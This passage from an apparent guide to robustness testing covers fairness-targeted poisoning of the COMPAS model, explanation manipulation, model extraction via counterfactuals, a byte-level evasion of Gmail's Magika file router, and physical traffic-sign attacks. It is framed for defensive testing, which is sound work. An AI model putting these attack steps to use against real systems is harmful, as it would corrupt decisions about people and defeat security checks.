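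Fairness corrections can also make a model less robust. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites research in which such corrections moved the training examples closer to the decision boundary on average, making them easier to attack. A tester should therefore repeat the robustness test after any fairness correction, even if clean accuracy hasn't changed.

### Attacks aimed at fairness

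The attacks so far affect fairness as a side effect. An attacker who can add training data could make a model unfair on purpose, which matters for a deployed model if the operator keeps retraining it. Solans and colleagues designed such a poisoning attack:

1. The attacker takes a separate set of records and relabels them, so that every member of the unprivileged group deserves the favourable outcome and every member of the privileged group deserves the unfavourable one.
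2. The attacker adds a false record to the training data and calculates how changing it would alter the trained model.
3. The attacker adjusts the false record until the trained model is as wrong as possible on the relabelled set. A model that is wrong about all of these people refuses the unprivileged group and approves the privileged one.
4. The attacker repeats this for more false records.

The poisoning attack was tested on the COMPAS data, records of 6,167 offenders in Florida, with a model that predicts whether someone will be rearrested within two years. It reduced the model's fairness more than its accuracy. A poisoning attack aimed only at accuracy had much less effect on fairness. An attacker who trained a substitute model could also do damage, but once the false records exceeded about 20%, the results became erratic and accuracy fell noticeably. False records designed for logistic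 regression also worked well against several other kinds of model, though less well against decision trees and random forests.

An operator who checks only accuracy after retraining could easily miss this. The simplest safeguard is to recalculate the fairness metrics each time on a test set that outsiders can't influence. Later attacks are more flexible. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) lets the attacker choose how much accuracy to sacrifice. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) works on models without gradients, so tree-based models may offer less protection than the earlier results suggest.

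Models trained to be fair may be easier to poison. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) also used the COMPAS data in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*. During training, they limited the model's fairness gap, which is the difference in error rates between racial groups, either among people who were rearrested or among those who weren't, whichever is larger. In the weaker attack, the attacker can only choose which genuine records to add and can't change their labels. The table gives the fairness gap on clean test data when the added records equal 10% of the original ones.

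| Limit during training | No attack | Random extra records | Most damaging choice of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The model with the strictest fairness constraint was the least fair after the attack. The attack mostly added records from the smallest subgroup, black defendants with the rarer outcome. A few odd records have little effect on an ordinary model, but a model that must treat the groups equally has to give them extra weight, which lowers its accuracy on everyone else. When the added records equalled 20% of the original data, the constrained models were barely more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome.

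The last column of the table exaggerates the contrast, because only the constrained models faced an attack that took the fairness gap into account. Under an attack designed only to reduce accuracy, the gap was 0.26 with no limit and 0.27 with a limit of 0, so the constrained model lost its advantage but was not clearly worse. Chang and colleagues also removed unusually difficult records from the training and test data and made them available to the attacker, which probably made the attack stronger than it would be in practice.

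*Like Oil and Water* (2025) finds that training methods meant to help a model's worst-served groups also amplify poisoned examples. It argues that defences against poisoning can also harm under-represented groups. This is plausible because a filter that discards unusual records will tend to discard the records of people who are rare in the data. An operator who uses such a filter should check which groups the discarded records come from.

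### Individual fairness as a robustness question

Group metrics compare averages, so they can miss unfair treatment of a particular person. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, start from a standard definition:

$$D\bigl(f(x), f(x')\bigr) \le L \cdot d(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

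Here *d* measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, *D* measures how different their outcomes are, and *L* is a constant. If two people differ only in sex or race, *d* should be zero or close to it, so their outcomes should be nearly the same. This closely resembles the definition of an adversarial example, with a change of protected attribute in place of a small change to the input.

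The simplest test copies each record, changes the protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) uses this method to find individual cases of discrimination. But a model that never sees the attribute always passes, even if it relies on a close proxy. Using census data, Yurochkin and colleagues measured the effects of both the protected attribute and a proxy, the labels "husband" and "wife".

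| Model | Balanced accuracy | Same decision whatever the sex and race | Same decision for "husband" and "wife" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 86.5% | 84.8% |
| Sensitive information removed from the inputs | 82.7% | 100% | 86.8% |
| Their method, SenSR | 78.9% | 98.4% | 93.4% |

The second model passes the simple test perfectly, yet 13% of its decisions still depend on whether the record says "husband" or "wife".

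To find such cases, Yurochkin and colleagues use a search much like PGD. For a person *x* with the correct answer *y*, it looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \; \bigl[\text{loss}(f(x'), y) - \lambda\, d(x, x')^2\bigr]$$

SenSR searches for altered inputs without penalizing changes along "sensitive directions", such as sex and the combination of other features that best predicts it. Other changes incur a penalty set by λ, so the search alters the sensitive features freely and the rest as little as possible. SenSR trains the model on these altered inputs, as adversarial training does with adversarial examples.

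They also tested a model that rates words as positive or negative. On average, it scored typically white names 7.01 points higher than typically African-American ones. With SenSR, which learned the sensitive directions from a general list of baby names, the gap fell to 0.30, while accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%. Training on the exact names in the test reduced the gap further, to 0.11. But in an unrelated comparison, that model's scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence with "Mexican" differed by 1.11 points, compared with 0.23 for the version that used the general list. As with fixed lists of jailbreaks, a good result on familiar examples may not carry over to new ones.

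Other robustness testing tools have close counterparts in fairness testing. *MAFT* (2024) estimates gradients from queries alone, as the ZOO attack does, so it can test a model for individual fairness without access to its parameters. Verification tools can sometimes prove that no unfair pair exists. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes a tool that certified some networks and, in more than 80% of cases, found more unfair pairs in less time than Fairify, an earlier verifier. As with robustness, caution is needed when a search finds nothing. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) warns that such a result does not automatically prove fairness.

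The group metrics are still necessary because a search that finds unfair pairs doesn't measure how common they are. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that gradient-based searches often produce unnatural records, so a large count may include people who could never apply. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) adds that such searches typically don't test whether gaps between groups are statistically significant.

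The analogy between fairness tests and adversarial examples fails when testers choose which changes to an input to permit. In a security test, the limits depend largely on facts about the attacker, such as whether a thief can alter an account's age. In a fairness test, testers have no facts of this kind to determine which people are similar enough to deserve the same decision.

The lender's second formula, 2*a* − *b* + 0.5*c* − 0.2, illustrates the difficulty. An applicant with 0.25 for income, 0.4 for debt and 0.6 for time in the current job scores 0.2 and gets a loan. Another applicant has the same income and debt but recently changed jobs after parental leave, so her third figure is 0.1. She scores −0.05 and is declined. If time in the job is a fair sign of a steady income, the applicants differ in a relevant way and the different decisions are justified. If it mainly penalises women for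 having children, the search has found discrimination. The algorithm can give either verdict, depending on how much weight the tester gives to a change in that figure.

Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no agreed measure of similarity, and suggest learning one from data. This makes the test practical, but someone still has to choose the data and decide which differences to ignore. People who understand the effects on applicants should help make these choices, and the lender should record the choices and the reasons for them alongside the test settings.

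## Combining robustness tests with explainability tests

A robustness test finds inputs on which a model fails, but it usually doesn't show which features made the attack work. Attributions are a natural way to identify those features, but few tools support this directly. *AI-Compass* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared seven earlier tools for testing deep-learning models, and none of them covered both adversarial robustness and interpretability.

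### Using attributions to diagnose an attack

The method is to calculate a record's attributions before and after the attack and subtract one set from the other. Take the small credit model, 2*a* − *b* + 0.5*c* − 0.2, and suppose that the average applicant is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), who scores 0.15. The attack with a budget of 0.1 moved the approved applicant from (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.5). The Shapley attributions are:

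| | Income | Debt | Time in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| After the attack | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Change | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.35 |

Income accounts for 0.20 of the 0.35 drop in the score, or 57%. The second row alone would be misleading, since it attributes the whole shortfall to debt because the altered income happens to equal the average. A loan officer who saw only the refused application would look into the debt, although the change to income lowered the score by twice as much.

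The shares also depend on the attack. The smallest L2 attack changes each figure in proportion to its weight, and income then accounts for 76% of the drop. The tester should therefore make the comparison under the limits in the threat model.

A second check is to restore one figure at a time and run the model again. Restoring income brings the score to 0.15, and restoring debt brings it to 0.05, so the lender approves in both cases. Restoring the time in the job gives a score of exactly 0, which is still a refusal. The attack would therefore have worked without changing the time in the job, but it required the changes to both income and debt.

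Comparing attributions before and after an input changes adds little for a linear model, because each attribution changes by the input's weight times the change in its value. A deep network has no such single weight for each input, so the comparison is more tempting but less reliable.

One reason that changes in attributions can describe an attack poorly is that features interact. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average 0.5. At (1, 1), each has an attribution of 0.375. If an attacker lowers only the first feature to 0.6, the attributions become 0.075 and 0.275. A quarter of the drop in the score is then attributed to the second feature, which the attacker did not change. The attributions reflect how the model works, since the second feature matters less when the first is small, but they are a poor guide to what the attacker did.

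The explainer itself can cause explanations to change. LIME, a common alternative to SHAP, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for random variations of one input, so two runs on the same record can differ. A tester can run LIME several times on the unaltered record and ignore any later change no larger than the differences between those runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which preprocessing choices, such as grouping ages into bands, also changed SHAP's results even though the classifier stayed the same.

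The most serious difficulty is that a deep network's attributions can change a lot while its output barely changes. A large change in attributions after a successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the attack worked through those features. Restoring features to their original values, one at a time or in groups, gives better evidence because it measures their effect on the decision.

### Measuring the stability of an explanation

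Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure instability by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

$$\text{instability}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\|E(x) - E(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

Here *E* is the explanation, and *x′* is any input close to *x*. Testers usually consider only inputs for which the model's decision stays the same.

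In the credit model, the ratio is 2 because the worst case is a change to income alone, which changes the attribution by twice as much. If the lender used the gradient as the explanation, the explanation would be (2, −1, 0.5) for every applicant and the ratio would be 0. Both explanations describe the model correctly, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no ideal value for the ratio and use it only to compare methods.

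In one test, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. In another, an almost invisible change to a photograph of a dog moved the network's confidence in the breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the map of important pixels looked completely different.

### Changing the explanation but not the answer

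An attacker can search for such inputs. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used a search much like PGD, but chose each step to change the explanation as much as possible and kept only images that the network still put in the same category. They tested three explanation methods on 512 ImageNet photographs. For a picture of a truck, they moved the region the explanation marked as most important to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the picture as a truck.

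Random noise had a measurable effect on the importance maps, though deliberate attacks, which search for damaging changes, were far more effective. When every pixel was randomly changed by 8 brightness levels up or down, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. That figure overstates the effect, because the noise mostly changed the rankings of individual pixels and left the overall shape of the maps intact.

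Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the false explanation in advance. Their attack minimises

$$\|h(x') - h_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

where *h* is the explanation map, *g* is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two aims. They could give a photograph of a dog the explanation map of a cat. The attack worked on six explanation methods, with 100 images for each, and on four network designs. In the main experiments, every image kept its category, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

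They trace the problem to the shape of the network's function. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient. An invented model that returns the larger of two features shows the extreme case. At (0.51, 0.50), the score is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so only the first feature matters. At (0.50, 0.51), the score is the same but the gradient is (0, 1). The instability ratio between these points is 100. Many neural networks have similar sharp corners because their neurons output zero until their input becomes positive.

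To fix this, they round off the corners when calculating the explanation but leave the model that makes the decision unchanged. With moderate rounding, the two gradients in the example become about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and the ratio falls to 5. Rounding recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and the rounded explanations were also harder to manipulate when attacked directly. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, has a similar effect. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad limits the instability ratio, though the limit is looser for models with steep gradients.

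A drawback of smoothing is that it explains a slightly different function. In the example, it assigns almost equal importance to both features, although the score depends on only one of them.

### Whether the explainer or the network is unstable

In the example with two features, both original gradients are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that the maps in their results accurately describe the network at each input, and that the network itself is fragile.

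Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They therefore also compare the change in the explanation with the change in the network's output or internal values. They tested seven explanation methods on three datasets, including records of 1,000 clients of a German bank. No method was completely stable, and SmoothGrad did best on average by these newer measures.

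In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticize many tests for using inputs that look alike to a person but that the network processes differently. In one of their examples, adding slight random noise to copies of an image made the network misclassify about half of them. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare explanations only between inputs with nearly the same score for the predicted category. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but it isn't sufficient, because the two inputs in the example above have identical scores and need different explanations.

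Recent comparisons of LIME and SHAP disagree:

- *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) finds LIME generally more stable under small changes. In one group of accurate models, the average sensitivity was 0.181 for LIME and 1.362 for a version of SHAP.
- *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) finds SHAP generally more stable than LIME.
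- *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scores both as highly unstable on bank and home-loan data.

The studies use different measures, models and data, so a lender can't tell from the literature which explanation method will be stable and has to test its own system. It can usefully measure the share of refused applicants whose main reason for refusal changes when their input data is altered slightly, within permitted limits, and the decision stays the same. If the main reason often switches between debt and income, the lender shouldn't present either as the reason.

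Existing proofs of stability cover a different property, which is whether the prediction stays the same when someone adds more features to those the explanation selects. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) note that earlier proofs needed heavily smoothed classifiers and often gave overly cautious guarantees, and they offer a probabilistic guarantee instead.

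Stability is also no evidence that an explanation is truthful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a developer can train a discriminatory model whose LIME or SHAP explanations look harmless.

### Robust training and legible gradients

Adversarial training may make explanations easier to read. For an ordinary image classifier, a map of the gradient often looks like scattered noise. Ghorbani and colleagues cite two 2017 papers, by Ross and Doshi-Velez and by Dong and others, in which networks that resisted attacks on their predictions were also easier to interpret. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) describes similar evidence that penalising large gradients during training improved robustness and made the attributions more coherent across the image.

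This may be because adversarial training discourages weights that add little accuracy. In the credit model, an attack can lower the score by up to 3.5ε, where 3.5 is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so every weight adds to the possible drop. In an image classifier, the same training would remove much of the network's sensitivity to scattered pixels and leave its sensitivity to larger shapes.

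A legible explanation map is weak evidence that the model uses the right features. People may prefer a map that outlines the dog even if the network relies on the grass, and *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* warns that existing methods make maps stable without guaranteeing that the features are right. Models with more robust predictions also don't always have more robust explanations. *eXIAA* (2025) tested an attack on explanations of ImageNet classifiers and found no such advantage for the design with the more robust predictions. The evidence on legibility comes from images, and a lender has little reason to expect the same benefit for a table of incomes and debts, which has no outline to recognise.

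### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A counterfactual explanation states a small change that would have altered the decision, such as "you would have been approved if your income had been 2,000 euros higher". Finding one is almost the same problem as finding an adversarial example. A standard counterfactual method minimises

$$(f(x') - s)^2 + \lambda\, d(x, x') $$

where *s* is the score needed for approval. The Carlini-Wagner attack has the same two parts, one for the decision and one for the size of the change, so both methods look for a nearby input on the other side of the decision boundary.

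The applicant from the previous section who had recently changed jobs had the figures (0.25, 0.4, 0.1) and a score of −0.05. Under the L2 measure, the nearest point on the boundary is about (0.269, 0.390, 0.105). An adviser would describe this change as slightly more income, slightly less debt and slightly more time in the job, while an attacker would enter the same figures on a false application.

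In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) prove that, under certain settings, a counterfactual explanation method and an adversarial attack give identical answers for a locally linear model. They also compare methods on real data by ranking the features by how much each method changes them and checking whether the rankings match. The table gives the average rank correlations for a neural network on census data. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same.

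| Attack | Gradient-based counterfactuals | Counterfactuals limited to realistic records |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool, another gradient-based attack | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| An attack limited to realistic records | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Adversarial attacks and counterfactual methods match most closely when they search in the same way. The comparison overstates their similarity in practice because the counterfactual methods could change every feature, including age, which a lender giving real advice would not allow.

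Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also treat counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent, and say they differ in what the changes to the input mean. For the lender, the difference is whether the right answer changes along with the input. The lender can't use the formula to distinguish a debt that the applicant has paid off from one that the applicant has understated, but can check a bank statement.

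A lender that already produces counterfactual explanations can reuse them in robustness tests. Each one gives an estimate of how far a refused applicant is from approval, which is also an upper bound on the change that an attacker needs. The permitted changes differ, though, because an attacker can lie about facts that an honest applicant can't change, such as the length of last year's employment. The simulated attack should therefore be able to change every field that the lender doesn't verify.

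Counterfactuals are also fragile, because an applicant who follows the advice exactly ends up on the decision boundary, where a rounding error or a retrained model can lead to another refusal. A robust counterfactual recommends a point far enough past the boundary that every point within a set distance of it also leads to approval.

### How explanations reveal the model

Explanations can help an outsider copy a model. An outsider could recover all three weights from two explanations in the table of attributions at the start of this section. Income fell by 0.1 and its attribution fell by 0.20, so its weight is 0.20 / 0.1 = 2. The same division gives −1 for debt and 0.5 for time in the job.

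In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) measured how many queries it takes to reproduce an image classifier. They compared copies trained to match only the original's outputs with copies trained to match its gradients as well. The table gives the approximate number of queries needed in each case.

| Original model | Outputs and gradients | Outputs only |
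|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, single layer | 1 | 1,000 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 100 | 10,000 |

Gradients make a model much easier to copy because each one contains a number for every input feature. For two larger CIFAR-10 networks, they reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of only about ten. SmoothGrad, which makes explanations more stable, gave practically no protection against copying.

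Counterfactuals reveal a linear model even faster. The change recommended to the applicant above was about (0.019, −0.010, 0.005), which is proportional to the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. Since the new point also lies on the boundary, this one counterfactual determines the whole decision rule. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one counterfactual is enough whenever the distance measure is smooth, as L2 is. With L1 or L∞, the number needed is at most the number of features plus one, and robust counterfactuals double the total. These results assume exact counterfactuals with no limits on any field. Even so, needing 31 queries to extract a model with 30 features is little protection, and no more than showing applicants their scores would give.

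Models with curved boundaries are harder to copy. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, show that an outsider can still copy them when only refused applicants receive counterfactuals, though this restriction makes copying more difficult. For one class of smoothly curved boundaries and random queries, the copy's error shrinks in proportion to *n* raised to the power −2/(*d* − 1), where *n* is the number of counterfactuals and *d* the number of features. Halving the error takes twice as many counterfactuals with three features and 32 times as many with 11. An attacker who chooses queries cleverly may need fewer.

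### Giving reasons without giving away the model

A lender could respond by withholding explanations, but refused applicants then couldn't correct a wrong figure or work out what to improve. Otto and colleagues cite the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions and guidance for banks as sources of pressure for transparency. Copying the model can even help applicants. Dissanayake and Dutta note that people might pool their explanations to judge their chances before applying, because applying for a credit card can lower their credit score.

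Milli and colleagues list legitimate reasons for secrecy: the model's commercial value, the risk of gaming, and possible leaks of training data. The risk of gaming is the weakest reason if the lender checks its inputs, because an applicant who knows how heavily the model weighs income still needs a genuine payslip.

The lender can reduce the leak without withholding reasons. It can give each applicant the two or three main reasons in words, along with a rounded target that includes a safety margin, and keep the exact attributions for its own staff and auditors. Limiting repeated applications slows down a single attacker but does little against people who share their results. The applicant's explanation becomes a little less precise, so the lender should check that following the rounded advice still leads to approval.

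*Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) says that companies must assess this leakage when they release counterfactuals. A direct way is to collect as many explanations as an outsider could realistically get, train a copy of the model on them, and measure how often the copy agrees with the original on a separate set of applications. The tester then attacks the copy and submits the successful inputs to the real system, within the usual limit on attempts. Repeating the test with decisions alone shows how much risk the explanations add.

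## Testing the whole system under operating conditions

The parts around a model can block an attack, as the lender's manual review did, or make a new one possible, as its rounding of debts did. Studies of Gmail and of traffic-sign recognition in cars show that both effects can be large in real products.

### How a few bytes misdirected Gmail's malware checks

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes how Gmail scans attachments in stages, because its most thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every file. A quick scan first looks for known malware. A second stage identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Part of this routing relies on Magika, a neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of each file.

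Researchers, mostly from Google and Google DeepMind, attacked Magika rather than the specialised scanners. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner for Windows programs, which may miss malicious content in it. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so the researchers could run a white-box attack.

The first test ignored whether the altered files still worked, and changing five bytes misled Magika on 90% of files. The second test covered seven common formats and allowed only changes that kept the file working. The attack then needed 13 bytes to reach 90%, and it reached 100% with more changes. Requiring files to keep working made the attack only slightly harder.

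The 90% figure is the share of files that Magika mislabelled, not the share of malware that Gmail delivered. The study reports only one demonstration against the whole pipeline. With Gmail's permission, the researchers emailed a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had picked a file that popular antivirus programs missed, and they also had to get it past other rules that route attachments. Those extra steps could stop the file from opening on some recipients' computers. The demonstration shows that malware could get through this way, but not how often it would.

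The researchers then looked for a defence, assuming that Gmail would keep its new model secret and that attackers would train their own copies.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the same design | An attack built on one copy succeeds 35% of the time with ten bytes, and attackers who train more copies do much better |
| Read different, secret parts of the file | Success falls at first, but attackers with many copies get above 90% |
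| Adversarial training | Clean accuracy falls from 99% to 97% when training covers ten-byte changes, and below 90% for 15 bytes |
| Scramble the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them | An attacker with 512 copies succeeds 20% of the time with 50 bytes |

The last defence uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method, and adds less than a microsecond per file. Google has deployed it in Gmail. The 20% figure applies only to attackers who prepare their files on copies of the model. An attacker who can repeatedly query Gmail's own model does better, and the defence isn't meant to stop one who has the key and the parameters.

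Gmail adopted Magika because it recognises file types more accurately. Google says this allowed specialised scanners for malicious documents to check 11% more files. The change made users safer on ordinary attachments, but it also made Gmail's security depend on a model that its developers had neither designed to withstand attacks nor presented as robust to them.

A tester should therefore list every model that decides which checks an input goes through, even if that model makes no security decisions. The invented lender might use a small classifier to sort uploaded documents into payslips, bank statements and "other". If only payslips go through a forgery check, a forger could try to avoid it by making the classifier mislabel a forged payslip.

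### Why attacks on traffic signs failed on most cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's camera system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked whether such results hold for other cars. They tested four recent car models from best-selling US brands, using stickers meant to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

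Not every car recognised both signs, which left five pairs of car and sign. For each pair, the researchers tried three published attacks, each computed on two publicly available models. That made 30 combinations, and they drove past the sign three times for each. The attack succeeded every time in two combinations and failed every time in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers was 51.6%, measured against other academic models.

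Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car. One of these attacks had fooled other academic models only 18.9% of the time. The laboratory figures were therefore much too low for that car and much too high for most of the others.

Part of the gap comes from how the cars store signs. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Because such a car stores a sign after one clear view, an attack that makes it detect a false sign has to work only once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to work all the way to the sign.

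Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let *fᵢ* be the attack's success rate in stretch *i*. If the stretches are independent, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - f_i)$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five independent stretches, a hiding attack works 3.1% of the time and a false sign 96.9%. Averaging over video frames would give 50% for both. Real stretches are probably not independent, since a sticker that works at 15 metres is more likely to work at 12, so the gap should be smaller in practice.

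One published attack hid the sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. It averaged 56.8%, even though the researchers had computed the attack on the same model they were testing. Their estimate fell to 6.6% once they allowed for memory.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had memory. Another likely reason is that the cars' models differ from the academic models used to compute the attacks. The researchers couldn't check this because the manufacturers don't publish their models.

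An earlier simulation found a similar gap. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often four detectors recognised altered stop signs in real video. They fed those rates into a driving simulator that also tracked objects, planned a route and controlled the car. The most effective attack had a 71.2% success rate against its detector. Yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because it always registered the sign before it needed to brake.

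The 71.2% is misleading because it is an average over nine distance bands, and beyond 20 metres this detector never recognised the sign even without stickers. On the same measure, an unaltered sign has an "attack success rate" of 66.4%, so the stickers added less than five percentage points. A tester should always run the unaltered object through the same test and report both figures.

When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and for how large the sign looks to the camera, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points, so the earlier absence of violations didn't mean that the car was safe.

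### What comes between the model and the outcome

A whole system can differ from an isolated model in at least eight ways, and each needs its own test.

| Part of the system | Effect on an attack | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and compression | Blur, noise and compression can erase small changes | Capture and send altered inputs with the real equipment and settings, then compare success before and after |
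| Preprocessing | It may remove a change, or pass only part of the input to the model | Start from the raw file and record the values that reach the model |
| Distance and angle | An attack may work only from some positions | Report each position separately, along the path a real user would take |
| Several models voting | The vote helps if the models fail on different inputs | Attack the combined decision, not each model in turn |
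| Memory over time | One correct reading, or one false one, may settle the outcome | Test whole sequences instead of single inputs |
| Rate limits | They block attacks that need many queries | Attack from an ordinary account, then from several, and note when the limits take effect |
| Human review | People catch some attacks and miss others | Mix altered cases into the normal queue without marking them |
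| Drifting data | The model now receives inputs unlike those in the original test | Repeat the attacks on recent data |

Tests can easily get the distance to a sign wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues point out that in earlier studies the camera moved straight towards the stop sign, although real signs stand at the side of the road. They filmed along the direction of travel instead.

Research on protecting photos offers useful evidence about compression, because its adversarial changes are meant to survive. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that add small changes to photos to disrupt face recognition or other unwanted uses. Once someone has posted a photo, they can't adjust the change, but a website may resize or re-encode the file. The review distinguishes methods that survive this routine processing from those that survive deliberate attempts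 to remove the change. A robustness test needs the same distinction. If routine compression happens to block an attack, the tester should let the attacker plan for that compression and try again before counting the compression as a defence.

Voting may also protect less than it appears to. Suppose an attack fools each of three models on 10% of inputs and the majority decides. At least two models are wrong on 2.8% of inputs if their errors are independent, but on 10% if they all fail on the same inputs. Attackers look for inputs that fool all the models, and the Gmail researchers found that files altered to fool many copies of a model at once were also more likely to fool a model that wasn't used to make them.

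Combining different sensors raises the same problem. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the sensors and perception software of self-driving vehicles. Sixteen proposed combining sensors, such as cameras and laser scanners, as a defence, but often gave no evidence that this would stop the attack they described. Only a few studies tested attacks on systems that combine sensors. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes as surprising its finding that these systems are also vulnerable.

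When people review some of a model's decisions, the test should measure how many attacks they catch. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 altered applications. The model wrongly approves 50 and sends 150 to a loan officer, who catches 80% of those and approves the other 30. The whole system therefore approves 80 altered applications, or 8%. The estimate would be 5% if testers assumed that the officer caught everything, and 20% if they counted all 150 referred applications as approved. The test should also include a busy day, because an attacker can send enough applications to leave the officer less time for each. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not which applications are fake.

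Data drift can make an old robustness result obsolete even if the model and the attackers stay the same. *OODRobustBench* (Li et al., 2024) found that a model's robustness on shifted data is predictable from its robustness on ordinary test data. Li et al. also predicted and confirmed that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness on shifted data. An ordinary test is therefore a reasonable way to choose between two models, but the chosen model's score may not hold after the data change. A bank could test its fraud model separately on payments from December and from a quiet month. Monitoring after release can show when the bank needs to test again.

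### From a digital attack to a field trial

A full test on the live system is expensive, so it makes sense to find the obvious problems first. Each step in this sequence costs more than the one before and tests more of the system.

| Step | What the tester does | Main cost | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital attack | Alters the model's inputs directly | Computer time | The model has a weakness |
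| Simulated transformations | Applies random blur, lighting, compression or rounding to the altered inputs | More computer time, and work to choose realistic ranges | The weakness survives ordinary variation |
| Replay through the real pipeline | Sends altered inputs through an isolated copy of the whole system | Engineering time | The attack changes the final outcome |
| Authorised field trial | Attacks the product itself under controlled conditions | Equipment, staff, permission and safety measures | The attack works in the conditions tested |

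In the second step, the tester should build the variation into the attack as well as the evaluation. If *t₁* to *t_K* are random transformations, the attack looks for a single change δ that does the most damage on average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\bigl(f(t_k(x + \delta)),\, y\bigr)$$

The tester then measures success on new random transformations, since δ may work only on the ones used to find it. *Beyond Crash* (2026) took this approach to steer a self-driving system with images, varying the brightness, contrast, size and blur during the search. The attack later worked on a physical vehicle platform in both environments tested, even though the researchers displayed the image on a phone screen.

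For a car, the third step should be a closed-loop test, in which the model's output moves the car and so changes what the camera sees next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for running such tests on real hardware. *AD²* (2026) says that very little research has used closed-loop tests to examine the adversarial robustness of driving systems that go directly from camera images to driving decisions.

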